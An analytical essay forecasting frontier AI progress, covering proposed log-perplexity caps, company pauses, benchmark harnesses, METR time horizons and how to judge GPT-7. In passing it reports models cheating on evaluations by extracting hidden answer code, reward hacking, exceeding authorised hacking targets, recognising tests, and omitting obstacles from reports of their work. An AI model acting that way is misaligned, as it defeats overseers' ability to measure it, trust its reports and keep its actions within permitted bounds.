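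Anthropic held one model, Mythos, back for longer. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei said the company kept it from general release between February and June, and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. At the recent rate, ECI scores rise by nearly 5 points in four months, about as much as GPT-6 Astra added to OpenAI's previous best score. A delay that long could make a training method look as if it had stalled when it was still producing gains.

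### Pachocki's common limits

Companies have made these decisions one at a time, usually after something went wrong. Jakub Pachocki wants them to agree in advance on limits on log-perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. According to Free Press Journal, one possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A second limit, with its own conditions, would follow the first.

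He expects present methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well as models get better at recognising tests. AI will probably help with the checking too, but he doubts it will help enough for checking to keep up with pretraining.

A developer can measure log-perplexity before RL begins, so could stop before creating a finished model that it can't control. Log-perplexity may also indicate abilities that nobody has written a test for. But Pachocki set no initial limit or date, as PYMNTS points out, so his proposal doesn't yet delay any model.

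### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the published figures and agreed that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. He disagrees with the choice of measure, because a cap on log-perplexity would not restrict RL, which lifted o3 far above GPT-4.5 even though o3 had a worse loss.

He also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is. 凤凰网 lists some of his examples, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or formatting the training data differently from the test data. A small change could be enough. Suppose a model has a true log-perplexity of 0.69, and its developer makes it badly wrong about one token in a hundred, perhaps by training it on an unusual style of indentation. If the probability of each of those tokens falls from 90% to 0.1%, the measured loss rises by 0.01 × log(900), or about 0.07, to 0.76, the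 same as GPT-6.2 Astra's. A little further training could restore the normal style.

This trick costs the company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for log-perplexity. Making a finished model look weak on ECI is harder, because the company has to sell a worse product or lie about its scores. But nobody can measure ECI until the model is finished, which is too late if the danger begins inside the company.

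Kaplan's strongest objection is that a cap could push developers towards RL. They might take a smaller, cheaper base model and train it very hard on rewards, or move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the cap wouldn't count it. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a scoring mistake in even one can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. The summer's events support him on this point, since both companies paused RL in response to their incidents.

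Kaplan's evidence that larger base models are safer is weaker, and he calls it preliminary. Anthropic's automated audits scored misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, at 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The scores improve with the size and strength of the base model. But Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, and that may be why it scored best.

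He would keep log-perplexity as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research. A limit on training compute wouldn't be enough either. California's and New York's frontier AI laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold. Since June, Anthropic has been asking lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, which would bring more of its own models under the rules.

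### What a cap would do to GPT-7

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, considered a simple version of Pachocki's idea in which, for at least a few months, companies train no model with a lower log-perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, conclude that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

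They share Kaplan's worry about cheating and give an extreme example. A model could remain very capable without using the letter Z, but if it gave Z a probability of zero, its log-perplexity would be infinite as soon as a Z appeared in the test. Auditors would notice that, but they would need technical skill to catch subtler versions, and might have to retrain a model briefly to measure its real ability. In some cases, it is unclear whether a company is cheating. One that trains its model to predict several tokens at once, for example, may just have found a better method.

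Larsen and colleagues worry more about what they call an overhang. Under a cap, researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods and save them for later. If a company then broke the agreement, everyone relaxed it, or someone stole the methods, the next model could use them all at once.

Suppose ECI normally rises by 14 points a year, half from better base models and half from everything else. That split is close to Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models, though nobody knows whether it holds at OpenAI. A six-month cap on log-perplexity would then cut the gain over those months from 7 points to 3.5. If researchers had still found the other 3.5 points' worth of improvements during the cap, the first model after it could add them to its normal gain. GPT-7 would therefore seem to prove the sceptics right if it were released during the cap and wrong if it were released just after, even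 though the method worked equally well in both cases.

The cap might also have less effect than this. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough that post-training alone could produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then help build better models. They still support the proposal as a first standard that companies could extend. Even a temporary slowdown gives more time, and the companies might lift the limits gradually or never.

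### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and OpenAI soon did the same.

In the second essay, from 30 November, Amodei sets out what he wants from American law. According to UA.News's summary, companies would have to assess risks before training a model, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could block dangerous ones. Evaluators would have the same access as employees. The law would also restrict AI that builds its own successors, and bar companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability without matching safeguards. Amodei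 prefers that last rule to a limit on computing power.

Amodei isn't asking for a general halt, and thezvi quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop more powerful AI first. thezvi thinks this objection is weaker than Amodei supposes because the American lead is large.

His most specific proposal is to bar companies by law from using a significantly more powerful new model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version, with exceptions for safety and security work. Researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. The legal version could still slow them noticeably, because Anthropic has internal models from August, September and November, and at that pace its researchers would often be working one model behind.

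Anthropic has also moved the pretraining of its next flagship from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research runs continue. If the flagship run starts in mid-January and takes 90 to 120 days, as GPT-6 Astra's reportedly did, pretraining will end between mid-April and mid-May, and RL and safety tests will follow. Anthropic often trains with less compute than OpenAI, so it could finish sooner. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January.

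### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had disclosed this delay before the essay, in its S-1 of 26 October. An American company must file an S-1 before selling shares to the public. Among the risks to investors, Anthropic mentioned that it had recently put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

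Anthropic wrote in the same filing, as quoted by thezvi, that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors and forecasters therefore shouldn't read Amodei's essays as a promise to delay products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the delay because they saw neither the original schedule nor the new one. But it concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the schedule probably did change. That seems right. Anthropic is delaying a training run while continuing to sell new models, which is consistent with everything it told investors.

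A legal limit looks less likely to affect the next generation. Amodei names no bill in his second essay, and a draft that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress was much narrower. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

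### Trained, released and measured

A forecaster should therefore estimate separately whether a developer trains a much better model, whether it releases that model, and whether outsiders can measure the improvement. The first can happen without the other two. Anthropic's November model scores 186.3 on the company's own index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's staff already use the model, but customers can't buy it and Epoch AI can't test it.

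Even a released model may be hard to measure accurately. A company may give the full model only to selected customers, or add filters that block requests about hacking. Those filters would lower scores on cybersecurity tests even if the underlying model had improved.

Suppose "much better" means at least 14 ECI points above GPT-6 Astra, and the deadline is the end of 2027. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that someone trains such a model, a 75% chance that they release it if they do, and an 80% chance that outsiders can then measure the gain. The chance of all three is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80, or 48%. Someone can therefore be confident in the method and still think a visible success is slightly less likely than not.

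The last column of the table gives the chance that the model exists even though no outsider has measured it by the deadline, assuming that outsiders never report a large gain that isn't real.

| Assumption | Trained | Released, if trained | Measured, if released | All three | Trained, if no gain is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little holding back | 80% | 95% | 95% | 72% | 28% |
| Some holding back | 80% | 75% | 80% | 48% | 62% |
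| Better method, more holding back | 90% | 50% | 80% | 36% | 84% |

The lack of a visible gain is strong evidence that the method has slowed if developers release nearly everything, but weak evidence if they hold back half of their best models. The last row also shows why confidence in the method doesn't always make a visible gain more likely. Developers have more reason to keep a model private if it is much better at hacking or AI research.

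The pauses so far have mostly lasted weeks, so 50% is probably too pessimistic for a deadline a year away, though it might be reasonable for a deadline in March.

Evaluators inside the companies could reveal how unreleased models perform. If they had a 40% chance of publishing a usable score for a model its developer kept private, the total in the middle row would rise from 48% to 56%. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic already drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models. thezvi says evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access the companies promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

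## Whether higher scores mean greater capability

When outsiders get to test GPT-7, they will publish a list of scores. Scores on some tests overstate what models can do in ordinary work, as critics say, and some tests hide part of the improvement because they are too easy or badly set up, as developers often reply.

A test can overstate the ability of two models and still accurately measure the relative improvement from one to the next. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's work, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. Suppose an old model passes 40% of the tests and a new one passes 80%. If maintainers would accept half of the passing changes from each, the real success rates are 20% and 40%. Both scores are double the real rates, but the new model still succeeds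 twice as often as the old one. If maintainers would accept 60% of the old model's passing changes but only 40% of the new one's, because training has improved its ability to pass tests more than the quality of its code, the real rates are 24% and 32%, an increase of a third instead of a doubling.

So for GPT-7 it matters less whether scores exceed real ability than whether the gap is growing.

### Harnesses

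ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. A model has to discover each game's rules and goal by playing, and it scores higher if it needs fewer actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports two best scores for Astra on the unpublished games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference between them is the harness.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward any notes it writes but discards the private reasoning behind each move. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the private reasoning from one move to the next and to compact long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", which was 34 points above its best result on the standard harness.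 Access to earlier work apparently improved Astra's score more than longer reasoning about the next move did.

OpenAI had already encountered this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company turned on the same two features, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens. Without the features, Sol had to work out the game again at every move, and it could no longer see its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

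A change of harness can easily be mistaken for progress in the model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, used a different harness for each model. TNW had made the same mistake in its launch coverage. OpenAI also put the two scores side by side in its launch table, with a footnote about Astra's harness.

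| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Both with OpenAI's features | 38.3% (public games) | 99.9% (unpublished games) |
| Mixed | 7.8% | 99.9% |

Much of the improvement is real, though. Astra scored 24 points higher on the worse harness than Sol did on the better one, even though Sol played the public games, which seem easier. On the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% officially.

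ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies, and thinks a future AGI should manage with it. Customers use something closer to the adapter. Either would be fair for comparing GPT-7 with Astra if testers use it for both models, but only the standard harness leaves GPT-7 room to improve.

### Time horizons

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can do, which shouldn't have a ceiling as long as somebody keeps adding longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

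probability of success = σ( k × log₂(h / t) )

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, k is the slope and σ is the same function as in the ECI formula. When a task is as long as the horizon, the model's chance of success is σ(0), or 50%. A hypothetical model with a horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 2 hours, 95% on tasks of 20 minutes and 99% on tasks of 3 minutes.

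A company that can't tolerate mistakes will therefore get far less from a "10-hour" model than the name suggests. But if the slope stays the same from one generation to the next, all of these horizons grow by the same factor, so any of them can be used to compare generations.

Cheating causes a bigger problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon depended on how it scored such attempts:

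| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest number would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If Sol's successor had an undisputed horizon of 40 hours, that would be 3.5 times Sol's horizon under METR's usual rule, but about a seventh of it under the most generous rule.

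The problem may be getting worse. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that the two rules gave 5.7 and 13 hours for the earlier GPT-5.4, but it is an AI-generated news item and is less reliable than METR's own reports.

A model that becomes more honest can also look better, worse or unchanged. In this invented example, each model attempts 100 long tasks:

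| | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures | Score if cheating fails | Score if discarded | Score if cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| New model | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Real models may differ by this much. OpenAI reports that on difficult or impossible hacking tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. METR's usual rule seems the most sensible, since customers don't want faked results. But the rule can exaggerate the gain, because the old model might have solved some of those 40 tasks if it hadn't cheated.

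Even without cheating, exact horizons are uncertain. METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded suite nearly saturated. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that one statistical correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. A systematic error in those times as large as the difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR used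 more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could bias the results.

A doubling of a model's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to check how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models went through the easier range first, so their progress could have accelerated even if the doubling time stayed constant.

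METR's newest results came out on 20 November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

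### Work without an answer key

In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

The evaluation-design task is good evidence about the present level of AI, but it can't measure progress until some model scores above zero.

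OpenAI's own staff give models a wider range of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, between March and October 2026, the success rate of coding agents working on their own rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. At a success rate of about a quarter to a third, the length of task they could handle had at least doubled in seven months. These figures appear to show clear improvement, whereas the writer Ramez Naam had read OpenAI's earlier figures as flat.

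In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Projections from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that this task length has grown much more slowly at OpenAI than METR's trend would predict.

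Both readings can be right. The table shows what happens if METR's kind of curve is fitted to OpenAI's four success rates, treating the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changes, because the slope became flatter. Success on long tasks rose a lot, but the curve still implies many failures on short ones. The 80% values are only an illustration, since they come from extending the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the data, and their agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck.

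The agents may fail some short tasks because of the kind of work involved. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to run models for users. If a quarter of tasks at every length required something the agents lack, such as knowledge that only a colleague has, the agents could not reach 80% at any length, however much they improved at everything else.

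Naam's 33-fold gap also needs adjusting before anyone uses it to correct a forecast. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist who knows the field might work up to ten times faster. If the full factor applies, the remaining gap is about 3.3-fold, or 1.7 doublings. At one doubling every four months, real work would be about seven months behind the benchmark. That delay is modest if the gap stays constant, but serious if Naam is right that the gap is growing.

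TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work agents appear to have finished can also contain mistakes that people have to correct, sometimes at length. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, may make such mistakes harder to spot. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which goes through the company's safety report, they are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they describe what they have done.

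More output doesn't necessarily bring a proportional increase in progress, which may be why Anthropic's pace of progress only about doubled when it merged eight times as much code.

Tests can measure reliability more directly by repeating each question. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet test correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, the model's average success rate would be 91%. If it always solved some questions and never solved the rest, the average would be 62.5%. The second pattern would be much easier for an office to work with, because staff could learn which tasks not to give the model.

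### Cybersecurity and mathematics

Scores on hacking tests can exaggerate a model's level while hiding how much it has improved. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for Astra. Many of those vulnerabilities were old, so the models might have learned about them in training. OpenAI therefore built a second version from vulnerabilities of June to August 2026. Artificial Analysis lists Astra's knowledge cutoff as April.

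| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra relative to Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 1.3 times |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% | 7 times |

On the old test, Sol seemed to have most of Astra's ability. On the new one, both models did much worse, but Astra succeeded seven times as often as Sol. Scores may have dropped partly because the software was harder, not only because the models couldn't rely on remembered answers. OpenAI made the new test, so it would be valuable for an outside group to repeat the comparison.

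The gains extend beyond tests with prepared answers. During the evaluation, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI, experts also found that Astra, without its safeguards, could use unknown vulnerabilities to run its own code in hardened browsers. OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face in July, and nobody had set up that attack to demonstrate their ability. An attack on a real company is at least good evidence that hacking skills carry over to systems outside a benchmark.

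In mathematics, the best evidence now comes from unsolved problems. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, compared with Sol's 83.0%, so GPT-7 has almost no room to improve there. An unsolved problem has no published solution for a model to memorise, and mathematicians can check a proposed proof. OpenAI says Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and Astra produced two new results on the gaps between prime numbers.

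The strength of this evidence depends on who has checked the proofs. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer verify every step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. In November, thezvi mentioned a claimed Lean proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, but he hadn't yet examined it. A forecast shouldn't rely on a claim that large until independent mathematicians have confirmed both the statement and the proof.

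Counting solved problems can mislead even if all the proofs are right. Suppose a model can solve 2% of open problems. A company that tries it on 500 problems gets 10 successes, and one that tries it on 5,000 gets 100. If GPT-7 solves ten times as many problems as Astra, OpenAI may have tried ten times as many. On the other hand, each solved problem leaves the list, so newer models are left with harder ones. A fair comparison would test both models on the same problems with the same budget, and publish the failures too.

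### What the sceptics expected

The sceptics' view of models held up well on judgement but poorly on unfamiliar games. Sutskever compared models to a student who excels at competitions but not at the rest of the job. That fits METR's finding that models write good code and useless evaluations, though it fits the ARC-AGI-3 results less well. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed for each level. On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people.

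A model that generalises poorly shouldn't learn new games that efficiently, unless OpenAI trained it on many similar ones, which outsiders can't check. But the games are a narrow test, with fixed rules and definite goals, which is why ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

OpenAI's research tasks allow a rough test of LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. If each step has the same independent chance of ruining the work, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. In October, agents had a 46% success rate on shorter tasks, which implies 21% on tasks twice as long, but they managed 35%. In March, their 23% on shorter tasks implied 5%, and they managed 13%. These results don't cleanly refute the argument, because even if his formula held for each task, the average over a mixture of easy and hard tasks would fall more slowly than the formula predicts. Still, they give no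 reason to expect success on long tasks to collapse as his formula suggests.

LeCun also thinks models need an internal picture of how the world works. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote itself compact descriptions of each game, with the positions of objects, the rules and the next moves. A language model can therefore build something like a world model in a simple setting. This finding doesn't show whether it can do so for physical objects, because ARC-AGI-3 presents its games as grids.

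The harness results give Sutton some support. Astra learned from its own actions during a game, which he says language models can't properly do. But its parameters stayed fixed and what it learned was stored in the record of the conversation, whereas a person can usually remember the rules of a game without notes. When the standard harness dropped part of the record, Astra's score at maximum effort fell from 98.6% to 62.7%.

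Marcus is right that the surrounding software affects scores enormously, but the model itself has clearly improved too. Astra beat Sol by 55 points on the same standard harness, which his theory explains less well. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an even stricter test, in which Astra has to answer without writing any reasoning first. Astra's 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that models would pass about 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra nearly saturated their tasks, so the estimate is rough, but even its lower bound of 8 minutes is ahead of the forecast for 2028.

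The sceptics' most successful prediction is therefore that models would be weak at judgement. But people who expect the current method to keep working predicted the same weakness. Sholto Douglas, for one, thought RL had been shown to work only where answers are easy to check, and nobody has an easy way to check whether an evaluation is useful or a philosophical argument is good. METR's result is therefore what one would expect whether AI needs a fundamentally new method or developers haven't yet found good rewards for this kind of work.

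## What observations would settle the question

A forecast needs exact wording, or people will argue about the result afterwards. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. When models began proving dozens of obscure theorems, the author at first thought the prediction had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous after looking more closely. Whether GPT-7 will be a large gain is a much vaguer question, so the answer would probably be even harder to agree on.

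### A question with an answer

For OpenAI, a usable version would be:

If the first GPT-7 model goes on general sale by 31 December 2027, by how many ECI points a year will it improve on GPT-6 Astra?

Claude 6 and Gemini 5 each need a separate test that measures improvement over that company's first model of the current generation. Otherwise a company that trails its rivals could improve quickly and still seem to have failed.

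If OpenAI skips the name GPT-7, its best model on general sale at the deadline should be used instead. If it announces GPT-7 but restricts it to selected customers, the answer should be "not released", because that outcome provides little evidence about the training method.

Only models on general sale should count, because forecasters who choose the models after seeing the scores can also choose the trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's in-house index several ways, for example with only public models or only Opus models. A single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fitted the points quite well.

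The index also has to be fixed in advance, because rankings differ between benchmarks. Artificial Analysis puts Claude Fable 5.2 first on its index, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. The Artificial Analysis ranking also depends on the effort setting. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Fable 5.2 leads only at maximum effort, and the top models tie at 62 one setting lower. The simplest rule is to compare both generations at the highest setting that customers can buy.

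Epoch AI's index is still the best choice for the main question, but Todd's best guess is that mathematics drives it more at the high end, while Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 has 167 for software engineering. Any report of GPT-7's overall gain should therefore include its software score, because a model that gained 14 points overall but only 4 in software would be a limited success for a company that sells coding agents.

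Lee also gives Astra an overall score of 166 rather than 167, and GPT-5.6 Sol 162 rather than the 161.1 in Epoch AI's September table. Astra's lead over Sol is about 6 points with the older figures and 4 with Lee's. Both scores in the question should therefore come from the same edition, such as the one current 60 days after GPT-7 goes on sale.

Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method, which should help. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Direct comparison matters because two models' errors partly cancel when both are scored on the same tests. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.1 points when the errors are independent, but only 1.5 when the errors have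 a correlation of 0.5.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the institute's own test runs with results from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick flattering results. To settle this question, someone other than the developer should therefore test both generations with the same harness and produce at least four scores for each model, the minimum for a place on the index.

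### Thresholds

If scores rise by 14 to 16 points a year, a GPT-7 released on 3 September 2027, exactly a year after Astra, would score about 181 to 183. Epoch AI has also published a steeper trend of 16.6 points a year, which would give almost 184 (trend mentioned in Ivanov, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*).

Individual models scatter around any trend, so it is better to use bands. Suppose "on trend" means at least 10.5 points a year, "slowed" means 3.5 to 10.5, and "stalled" means less than 3.5. The upper boundary is halfway between the recent 14 points a year and the 7 that Ivanov's results suggest if base models stop improving. The lower one is halfway between 7 and nothing. Each threshold is 167 plus the yearly rate times the number of years since Astra:

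| Time after GPT-6 Astra | Score at 14–16 points a year | On trend | Slowed | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 174–175 | 172.3 or more | 168.8–172.3 | below 168.8 |
| 12 months | 181–183 | 177.5 or more | 170.5–177.5 | below 170.5 |
| 16 months (the deadline) | 186–188 | 181.0 or more | 171.7–181.0 | below 171.7 |

If the edition used for the comparison gives Astra 166, every threshold drops by a point.

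An early release would be hard to interpret. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the best score in early September 2026 was nearly 9 points wide, implying a standard deviation of about 2.7. With that much scatter, progress continuing at 14 points a year would land in the "slowed" band about 25% of the time after six months, 10% after twelve, and 4% after sixteen.

It is safer to measure the rate of improvement in calendar time, without subtracting the weeks when OpenAI had paused its training. Research usually continues during a pause, so outsiders can't tell how much the pause delayed the model. The choice could change the result. If GPT-7 came out after twelve months with a gain of 9 points, it would count as slowed, but subtracting two months of pauses would raise the rate to 10.8 points a year, and the same model would count as on trend. Anyone who prefers to subtract pauses can publish both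 rates.

The bands could also miss a speed-up. If AI research doubled the pace to 28 points a year, GPT-7 would score about 195 after twelve months. A score above 188 would be closer to that than to the 181 or so expected from the old trend.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) used a similar method to grade *AI 2027*, the authors' scenario of very fast progress. They divided the actual pace by the predicted one and got about 65%, which they later raised to about 75%. But averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. If the pass mark were three-quarters of the predicted pace, where "on trend" also begins here, whether their original evidence passed would have depended on the choice of average. With ECI, the averaging method is at least set before anyone knows GPT-7's score.

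### What would favor each position

Some sceptics dispute what the index's scores mean, so the index alone can't be used to test their view, but other observations can. Each cell in the table gives the result that would favor the corresponding position.

| Observation | Large gains continue (Pachocki, Kaplan) | Each gain costs far more (Ord) | Another method needed (LeCun, Sutton, Karpathy, Sutskever) | Credit to what surrounds the model (Marcus) |
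|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity of GPT-7's base model | 0.70 or lower, with new abilities | little change, or a fall that took a far larger run | 0.70 or lower, with the same old failures | no clear prediction |
| Long RL run with a target set in advance | reaches the target | flattens below it | reaches it only where answers are easy to check | no clear prediction |
| Best model's price per completed task, same tasks | falls | rises | no clear prediction | no clear prediction |
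| Length of real tasks done with 80% reliability | grows with ECI | no clear prediction | barely grows | barely grows without better tools |
| GPT-7's lead over Astra in a plain harness | mostly remains | no clear prediction | no clear prediction | mostly disappears |
| Design, if OpenAI discloses it | the same two training stages | the same stages with much more compute | a model that keeps learning in use | built-in software that follows exact rules |
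| GPT-7 beats GPT-6 Astra on ECI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Astra's level of performance gets cheaper | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak results on work that nobody can easily check | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last three rows settle nothing, because all four positions predict them. They will probably also get most of the headlines.

The next log-perplexity value should show whether the steep fall of 2026 was a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests it may have been. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. On gw's account, the company fixed its problems and applied its saved-up improvements, using computing power that was already available. gw doesn't claim to know this, but prefers it until someone offers a better explanation.

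The two accounts lead to clearly different forecasts. If the fast line that Cotra and Denain fitted continues from GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released in September 2027 would have a log-perplexity of about 0.64. If the rate returns to that of 2022 to 2025, even the unreleased model's 0.73 would have improved only to about 0.71 by then. Pachocki's window lies between them. OpenAI would have to use the same code and tokenizer as before, or correct for any change. A shared test for all the leading companies would be better still, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build one fairly easily.

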